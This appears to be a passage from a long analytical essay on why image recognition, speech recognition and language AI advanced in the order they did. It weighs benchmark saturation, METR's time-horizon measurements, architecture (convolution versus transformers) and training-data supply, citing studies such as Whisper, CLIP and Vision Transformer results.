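The finding that nearly half of the tests are saturated depends heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. It treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that enormous tests don't dominate. Take a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%. The paper's method gives a saturation index of 0.79, which counts as high. Using all 1,000 questions gives about 0.0005, which is very low. In the paper's own check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands when the calculation used the full number of questions, although the ranking of the benchmarks remained similar. The ranking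 is therefore more trustworthy than the count of saturated tests.

Age and test size had the most consistent links to saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Every benchmark in the sample was text-only, so the results can't show whether vision tests saturate faster than language tests.

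### One scale for every field

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of those tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

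METR began with software tasks, and in July 2025 it extended the method to other fields in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and c is the chance of guessing right, such as one in four on a four-option question. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a 100-minute horizon and no chance of guessing right would succeed on 77% of 25-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

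METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks covered programming, contest mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and simulated robotics. METR compared them with its own software tasks and with road data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

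In programming, mathematics and science, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary software by clicking and typing, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

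Poor perception may account for part of the delay. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failed attempts it sampled. The models often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where a model can read a web page as text instead of looking at a picture of it.

Self-driving was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, its horizon would grow 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a horizon that doubles every four months. If those rates held, the gap would keep growing, whereas computer use would stay two years behind.

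The driving figure is less certain than the others. METR converted the average distance between takeovers by the human driver, as recorded by surveys and tracking apps, into time. If the average time between takeovers is k and the risk is constant, the chance of driving for a time t without a takeover is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half at t = 0.69k. But drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed to check.

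The method fails for video because longer videos are barely harder for models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, far above the horizons for programming. That figure reflects the choice of video length as the scale more than the model's skill, because a question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments, and a person with a video player can skip to them.

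METR checked whether the irrelevant footage was the cause. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a test whose creators had marked the segments needed for each answer, and found little or no relationship between the length of those segments and the model's success. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison, under its rule of excluding any benchmark on which β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

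The scale can't establish the original order of vision, speech and language either. METR's comparison included no speech test, and it listed ImageNet only as a possible future experiment. People recognise a familiar object at a glance, so even a perfect image classifier would have a horizon of seconds by this measure. A long horizon in one field, on the other hand, does not imply general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that a similar analysis of chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

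### When the tasks became too short

AI models' time horizons soon became too long for the software tasks METR used to measure them. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling about every four months and that the update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

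The exact time horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's previous set of tasks. The range is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because that set had too few long tasks. The growth rate is more dependable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those completion times could still raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

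Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Horizons for computer use were only a minute or two in 2025. If the same pattern holds there, computer use may have been closer to catching up than those horizons suggested.

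Progress is also uneven within text. In some of METR's new tests, quality is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

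Choosing tests that a program can mark probably exaggerates the overall pace. Developers can train models on similar tasks, and a METR researcher acknowledged in January 2026 that the organisation mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. That doesn't make the difference between fields an illusion. If the human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3 in opposite directions for software and computer use, the gap in 2025 would shrink from at least 40-fold to about 8-fold, and the delay from about two years to one. The error could be larger, since the times for computer use were rougher than those for METR's own tasks, but only a very large error would close the gap.

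For vision and language, the dates when machines first beat people depend too much on the choice of test to be strong evidence. Neural networks began to beat older methods on photographs in 2012 and in translation in 2016. Those dates are more reliable, and the four-year delay between them still needs an explanation.

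## Did the right architecture decide the order?

According to the architecture explanation, translation lagged photo recognition by four years because researchers had the convolutional network for pictures but nothing comparable for text until Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. If that is right, language overtook vision once it had a better architecture.

### Why convolution suits pictures

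A convolutional layer scans a picture with small filters. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three channels: red, green and blue. A 3×3 filter covers nine pixels at a time, with one weight per pixel in each channel, so it has 9 × 3 = 27 weights. The network multiplies the 27 values under the filter by these weights, adds up the results and writes the sum at the matching position in a new array. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, which is called weight sharing. A layer with 64 filters turns the three colour channels into 64 new ones, using only 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights.

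A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output values. Between the same two arrays, it would need 150,528 × 3,211,264 weights, or about 480 billion, roughly 8,000 times as many as AlexNet had in total. It would also have to learn to detect edges separately at every position in the picture, which would take far more examples.

### How attention changed text

Before 2017, the usual neural network for text was a recurrent one. It processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the state, in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next token. The best-known version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997 and adds controls over what the state keeps and discards.

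This design tends to lose early details of a long passage, because everything the network retains has to fit into the state. It also wastes the capacity of graphics chips, which can do thousands of multiplications at once, because the network can't compute step 500 until it has finished step 499.

The transformer replaces the running summary with attention, which lets each position look directly at the others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token i in view, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

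s_i = (q · k_i) / √d

w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Here d is the length of the query and n is the number of tokens in view. The output is the average of the values weighted by w. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output comes mostly from the first. Distance doesn't matter, so a pronoun can draw on a name forty words back as easily as on the previous word.

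The layer can compute its result at each position without its results at other positions, so during training a chip can process a whole passage at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a million query-key pairs, and one of 2,000 tokens has four million.

### Photographs without convolution

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested how much convolution matters by leaving it out. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, they cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 picture becomes a sequence of 196 patches. This Vision Transformer had to learn from the training pictures which patches were next to each other.

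The Vision Transformer's success depended on the number of training pictures. Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, without strong measures against overfitting, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The researchers then used random subsets of JFT, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled pictures. With 9 million pictures, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to a half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

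Convolution therefore makes up for a shortage of data. AlexNet's training set, also from ImageNet, was well within the size range where convolution helps. This is good evidence that architecture contributed to vision's early lead. It is harder to say how much, because the transformers of 2020 also had training methods and chips that nobody had in 2012.

The transformer's advantage on large image collections may have come partly from being compared with weak models. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pointed out that many comparisons used the original ResNet, a design from 2015. They trained a newer convolutional family, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled pictures, adapted it to ImageNet and compared it with published Vision Transformers. The scores below count only each model's first guess.

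| Network | Type | Estimated pretraining compute (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final training stage raised the NFNet score to 90.4%. The comparison isn't exact because the transformers trained on an earlier version of the collection, which had about 3 billion pictures, and NFNet was designed for the chip used in the comparison. But *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion with another convolutional design and a smaller public collection. With enough data and compute, both architectures can classify photographs about equally well.

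### Text without attention

For text, the older networks did fall behind. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but predicted later tokens less well. We would expect this if the LSTMs were losing useful details from their state.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much more compute LSTMs need than transformers to reach the same loss. They trained small models of both architectures, with up to 29 million weights, on the same collection of web pages, then fitted a scaling law to the best loss each architecture reached at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.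 To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, the gap grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77-fold.

The measured gap is large enough to show that the design mattered, but the larger figures are much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, around 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that this extrapolates the results across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because their error signal reached back only 32 tokens during training, while the transformers worked on passages of 128.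 Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Transformers have an advantage outside language too. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. If one design helps with text, speech and pictures, it can't by itself explain why text pulled ahead.

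### How much progress came from architecture?

Researchers often measure improvements in AI software by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance. These savings come from better architectures, training methods and data. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute needed fell 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, not counting the effect of better data. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The next largest part, 3.7-fold, came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the other changes they tested each saved less than half the compute.

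The total is very uncertain because it depends on extending the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer's share was the largest throughout.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, seem to contradict this. They paired each of seven model designs with each of seven text collections, one design and one collection for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, while newer model designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Millidge (2025) made a similar argument earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

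The two results are compatible because they cover different changes. Patel and Han's oldest model is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their 3.7-fold figure excludes the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues trained everything on one collection of text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better data. Together, the results suggest that the switch to transformers was very important and that later refinements saved much less compute. Patel and Han add that the refinements also kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit not captured by compute savings.

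This also makes published rates of progress hard to interpret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which agree that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Much of that could come from using the transformer at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that share the same improved design. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The agreement between the three estimates is also less reassuring because the wider set that Epoch AI collected ranges from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

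The compute needed for vision also fell sharply. According to a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That is about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for language. The vision figure is for reaching a low, fixed level of performance, while the language figure is for training with growing amounts of compute, so the difference between them is not evidence that software improved much faster for text than for pictures.

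### Recurrent networks that can keep up

Language may not have needed attention, since a recent network without it has outperformed transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM reached a lower loss with the same compute, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude of compute. xLSTM's own developers ran the comparison, but it was far larger than the experiments on the old LSTM.

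Newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM avoid the old bottleneck by making each update linear. The new state is the old one multiplied by some numbers, plus some others. Two linear updates in a row equal a single linear update, so a chip can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then merge the two results. The updates of a classic LSTM aren't linear, so a chip has to do them in order.

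The fixed-size state still causes problems. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on two kinds of programming puzzle. Transformers were nearly perfect at looking up one entry in a long list but failed to follow a variable through many changes. A recurrent network had the opposite strengths, and a model combining the two did well on both puzzles.

Merrill and colleagues then built a mixed model with 7 billion weights by replacing the attention in three quarters of a transformer's layers with a recurrent mechanism. It matched the original transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer training tokens, so language didn't need a network made entirely of attention. It seems to have needed a design that chips could train quickly on long passages, and the transformer was the first such design to succeed at large scale.

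Researchers disagree about whether a new design could again change the rate at which loss falls. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of today's models fix the scaling-law exponents, so design details shift the curve without making it steeper. Merrill and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in exponents between their mixed models and transformers, though their estimates were imprecise.

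In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) added layers to a transformer partway through training. An ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match its performance at 10^20 operations, and the researchers project that this factor will rise to 2.7 at 10^25. Even if that projection holds, the gain is small compared with the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

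### Why 2012?

The biggest weakness of the architecture explanation is timing. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues described a convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes, and Smith and colleagues note that companies were using deep convolutional networks more than 20 years ago. Convolution suited photographs just as well in 1989 as in 2012, so its fit can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did.

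Speech doesn't fit this explanation either. The acoustic models that cut error rates around 2010 were mostly plain networks of fully connected layers, so speech recognition improved without a specialised architecture.

For text, the transformer's timing fits better, but only partly. Google's neural translation system, the first breakthrough in everyday language, came out the year before the transformer. The transformer fits the later change much better, since language models gained their general ability only after 2017, and both BERT and GPT-3 are transformers.

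Having the transformer earlier might not have helped much. At around 10^15 operations, the smallest scale for which Gundlach and colleagues give a comparison, it reduced the compute needed about eightfold. The reduction became dramatic only with much more compute and enough text to train on.

Vision has also had the transformer since 2020, and it has not regained the lead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted the training method that had worked well for language, hiding some of the patches in each picture and training the network to predict them. The network scored 79.9% on ImageNet, two points better than with no pretraining but four points worse than after pretraining on labelled pictures. With the same architecture and a similar training task, pictures still gave a smaller benefit than text.

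Architecture affects how well a model performs with a given amount of data and compute. That helps explain why convolutional networks did so well with about a million photographs, and why language models improved so quickly as they grew. But it doesn't explain why laboratories had enough data and compute for photographs by 2012 and for general language ability only several years later.

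## Did the supply of data decide the order?

According to the data explanation, photographs came first because researchers had ImageNet, and language pulled ahead once they could train models on web text. The table compares the landmark systems' training data. The GPT-3 figure comes from *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), and the word counts for speech assume 150 spoken words a minute.

| Year | System | Training data | Source of the right answers |
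|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Neural acoustic models | 309 hours of phone calls (about 3 million words) | Human transcribers |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1.2 million photographs | Human labellers |
| 2017 | Google's image network trained on JFT | 300 million pictures | Software that combined clues from the web |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens of text | The text itself |
| 2021 | CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures | Captions already on the web |
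| 2022 | Whisper | 680,000 hours of audio (about 6 billion words) | Transcripts already on the web |

AlexNet and GPT-3 trained on roughly similar amounts of raw data. AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, hold about 180 billion colour values, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. But AlexNet had one correct answer to learn from per photograph, while GPT-3 had one for nearly every token, or about 250,000 times as many in total.

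### Text comes with its own answers

Because the next word always serves as the answer, a ten-word sentence yields nine training questions that nobody has to label.

Self-supervised learning also works for speech and pictures, but it achieves less there than with text. By 2021, speech researchers had trained networks on a million hours of recordings without transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a network turns sound into useful lists of numbers but can't write anything down until engineers also train it on transcripts. A language model trains by continuing text, and people can use it the same way. It answers a question by completing "The capital of France is", and GPT-3's users could set it new tasks by giving it text to continue.

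Text is also plentiful. Potter cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and notes that robotics has no comparable stock. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that text training sets have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, GPT-3's successors would have been training on the whole stock in 2025. But the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so growth must have slowed.

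### Old algorithms, new datasets

In 2016 the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that datasets had been holding AI back more than algorithms had. He listed six well-known advances and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
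| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets less than three. The dataset was newer in all six cases, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the dataset and the algorithm were equally likely to be newer each time.

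These cases aren't comparable to coin tosses, though, because Wissner-Gross chose both the cases and the dates after the fact. He counted only successes, so a dataset that sat unused for twenty years could never appear on the list. He also dated algorithms from their first version and some datasets from their latest. He treated GoogLeNet as a variant of a 25-year-old network, although it won the contest because of changes made since then. He counted Watson's library as one year old because IBM had updated it in 2010, although one of its sources, Wikipedia, had been online since 2001. The first case is also doubtful. Wissner-Gross describes it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the best systems still got 43% of the words wrong on Switchboard a year later.

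A fairer test applies his comparison to the three breakthroughs whose dates need explaining. AlexNet fits well, since in 2012 convolutional networks were 23 years old and the ImageNet contest data was only two. Speech doesn't fit, because the improvement around 2010 didn't come from new data. Switchboard dates from the 1990s, and neural acoustic models cut the error rate on it by about a third using the same 309 hours of training speech as the older models.

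GPT-3 reverses the pattern. The transformer was only three years old when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but Wissner-Gross's own list shows that by 2005 Google had gathered more than 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, six times what GPT-3 learned from. Google's collection was private and probably messier, but a shortage of text can't be why Google had no GPT-3 in 2005.

Wissner-Gross speculated that the algorithms for machines that write long compositions and pass exams might already exist and need only the right data. Language models now do both, but the first to do them well were transformers, an architecture Google published the year after he wrote. Algorithms also improved in vision. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* analysed about a hundred ImageNet models and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

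### What a bigger collection buys

Experiments that vary the data are more informative than dates. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) starts from the odd fact that chips and vision networks had grown for five years, but the standard training set still had about a million pictures. The researchers, at Google and Carnegie Mellon, therefore trained a 101-layer network on the 300 million pictures in JFT. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. For example, it sometimes labelled tortoiseshell glasses as tortoises.

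After further training on ImageNet, the network named 79.2% of test pictures correctly on its first guess, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Using 250 times as many pictures thus raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The gain was larger for finding and outlining objects in a scene. When Sun and colleagues trained on subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, scores on these tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

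They reasonably thought their result understated the value of data, because just four passes through the collection took two months on 50 chips and left no time to tune the training. But the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest kept falling steeply until 2017 while the training pictures stayed the same. ImageNet may have let neural networks overtake the older methods, but more labelled pictures did not drive the gains that followed.

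Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, varied the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error followed the same kind of curve:

error = α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and α and β are fitted constants. β ranged from −0.07 to −0.35, depending on the task. For translation it was −0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much data (2^(1/0.128)). At −0.35 it takes about 7 times as much, and at −0.07 about 20,000 times.

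The curve is flat at both ends. With very little data, a network does hardly better than guessing, and with a great deal, its remaining errors are ones that more data can't remove. The supply of data could therefore decide the order in which the fields advanced if one field still had too little data to do much better than guessing while another had enough. Speech translation is an example.

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio collected from the web. They used a standard transformer so that nobody could credit the results to a new design. They also trained a medium-sized version on fractions of the data. BLEU, in the last column, scores a translation by its overlap with human translations.

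| Hours of training audio | English word error rate | Word error rate across many languages | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

Trained on 3,405 hours of audio, the model could transcribe English poorly but could not translate at all. English transcription improved quickly with more data and then levelled off, perhaps because the model was approaching human accuracy, or perhaps because it was too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the data. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's share of the data.

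### Unfamiliar recordings

Whisper set no record on the tests that speech researchers had competed over. It got 13.8% of the words wrong on the phone calls in Switchboard. IBM's recogniser had got 4.3% wrong a year earlier, but IBM, unlike OpenAI, had built its system for such calls.

The fairer comparison is with wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on transcribed audiobooks and matched Whisper's 2.7% error rate on a test of clearly read audiobooks. On other recordings, including meetings, dinner parties and phone calls, wav2vec 2.0 got an average of 29.3% of the words wrong and Whisper 12.8%. On a set of 25 varied recordings, Whisper's error rate was within about a percentage point of that of professional transcribers.

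Radford and colleagues conclude from this that tests of human parity compare people and machines after very different preparation. A person has usually had no practice on recordings from the test's source, but the machine has often trained on hundreds of hours of them. The machine can therefore match people on that test and still make twice as many errors as people do on other recordings. That difference in preparation causes much of the delay between human parity and reliable use, and broader training data reduces it. The comparison with wav2vec doesn't completely isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in training method.

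*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) goes a little too far in taking Whisper as evidence that scale and diversity can replace careful curation. OpenAI's researchers wrote filters to remove transcripts that other software had produced, and they inspected the worst sources by hand. They still missed some bad data. Whisper had 9,000 hours of material for translating Welsh, more than for French or Spanish, yet it translated Welsh badly. Most of that material was actually English speech with English captions.

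### Captions in place of labels

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, using the text that accompanied them instead of hand-made labels. Whisper later did roughly the same for speech.

*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes training two networks together, one that turns each picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each caption. Given a batch of N pictures and their N captions, the training program compares every picture's list with every caption's list. It then adjusts both networks so that the lists become more alike for the N matching pairs and less alike for the N² − N mismatched pairs. A batch of four pictures and their captions has 16 possible pairs, 4 matching and 12 mismatched.

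Image recognition became general by learning from language. To sort photographs with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the caption closest to the picture. Adding a category takes one more caption. CLIP also held up better on unusual pictures than ImageNet models with the same accuracy.

How general it became is disputed. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, suspected that CLIP-style models mostly recognise things that appeared many times in their training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, counted how many training examples had each concept in both the picture and the caption, and compared the counts with the models' scores.

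| How often the concept appears in training | Small model, 12 million pairs | Large model, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | 16.5% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 times | 25.6% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 times | 32.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 times | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 times | 57.1% | 76.7% |

For every tenfold increase in a concept's frequency, accuracy rises by about 10 points in the small model and about 6 in the large one. The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most like the test pictures, and also in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures. Since more than two thirds of the concepts are very rare in web collections, Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the key to real generalisation "remains to be found".

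The first row of the table makes that conclusion look too strong. The large model got 60.4% right on concepts for which the researchers found no training examples. The counting method misses many examples, so some must exist, but the model may also be working out unfamiliar categories from related ones. Rare concepts could also be harder for reasons other than a lack of training examples. The researchers' test of 290 rare concepts includes wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, which people also confuse with similar animals. The accuracy of OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the study dropped from 75.5% on ImageNet to 45.3% on that test, while the best model's dropped only from 83.4% to 71.9%.

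The frequency rule doesn't favour language over vision. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar effects of frequency when language models answer factual questions or do arithmetic. If both fields need exponentially more examples of rare things, the difference between them must have another cause, such as what a model learns from each example.

### Hidden words and hidden patches

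BERT learned by filling in hidden words. Researchers had tried the same exercise with pictures even earlier, but it took years longer to work well there. Kaiming He and his colleagues gave three reasons for the delay in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021).

Architecture was one reason that learning by predicting hidden parts of the input was harder with images than with text. Hiding part of the input is easy when the input is a sequence of separate tokens, but awkward in a convolutional network, which slides its filters over the whole picture. The Vision Transformer removed this obstacle in 2020 by splitting the image into a sequence of patches. Architecture was not the only obstacle, though, because the model still scored four points lower when it was pre-trained to predict hidden patches than when it was pre-trained on labels.

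The next reason is that a word usually carries more information than a small patch of a photograph. To fill the gap in "The surgeon washed her ___ before the operation", a network needs grammar and some knowledge of surgeons. If the gap is a small square of sky in a photograph, the network can copy the blue around it and learn almost nothing. Kaiming He and colleagues hid about three quarters of each picture so that copying no longer worked.

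Their last reason is that a language network predicts missing words, which carry meaning in themselves, while an image network predicts the pixels of a missing patch. Predicting pixels requires a network to learn a lot about texture and shading, which matter little for recognising an object.

The roboticist Sergey Levine offers a deeper explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). Models that predict the next word learned to solve complicated problems, while models that predict the next video frame did not, even though video shows far more of the physical world than text does. Levine's explanation is that people write text. To predict a mathematical argument on a web page well, a network has to imitate some of the thinking that produced it, whereas to predict a video of a street, it has to imitate traffic and light. On this view, language models reconstruct the human mind from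 the text people have put on the internet.

If He and colleagues are right, models trained on pictures should catch up with language models once researchers find a hard enough training task and use enough pictures. If Levine is right, more pictures will improve the models' perception but do little for their reasoning.

Some researchers see text's advantage as temporary. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* points out that a caption such as "a dog playing in a park" omits the breed, the pose and the light, and predicts that video and sound will replace text as the core of the most capable systems within five to ten years. The Decoder reports a similar argument from researchers at Meta and New York University, who call text a lossy compression of reality. Text does lose information, but that may also be what makes it so efficient to learn from, because the person writing the caption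 has already picked out what matters, such as the dog, and left out details like the blades of grass.

### Pictures without words

Image models trained without language had long done worse than CLIP when used to answer questions about pictures. Many people blamed the missing captions, but Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, noticed that the image-only models had also learned from smaller and narrower collections, often ImageNet. They trained both kinds of model on the same 2 billion web pictures, giving the captions only to CLIP. They then connected each image network to the same language model and tested the pairs on 16 sets of questions.

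CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion weights. The image-only models kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size in the study, and beat CLIP's average score from 5 billion upward. Image-only models trained on ImageNet did worse and didn't improve with size. That supports He and colleagues' view, since the gains came from more varied pictures and larger networks rather than from captions or a new training exercise.

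The image-only models had been weakest on charts and documents, so Fan and colleagues kept only the pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, about 26 million of the 2 billion in the collection (1.3%). A 2-billion-weight model trained on these, with each picture repeated many times, scored 40.4% on questions about charts and documents. The same model trained on the full collection scored 26.8%, and CLIP scored 36.1%. Because the selected pictures were full of writing, Levine could fairly reply that the model had learned from human symbols after all. The tests also relied on a language model to understand the questions and put the answers into words, so they show that image-only training can teach a network to see but provide little evidence about whether it can teach a network to reason.

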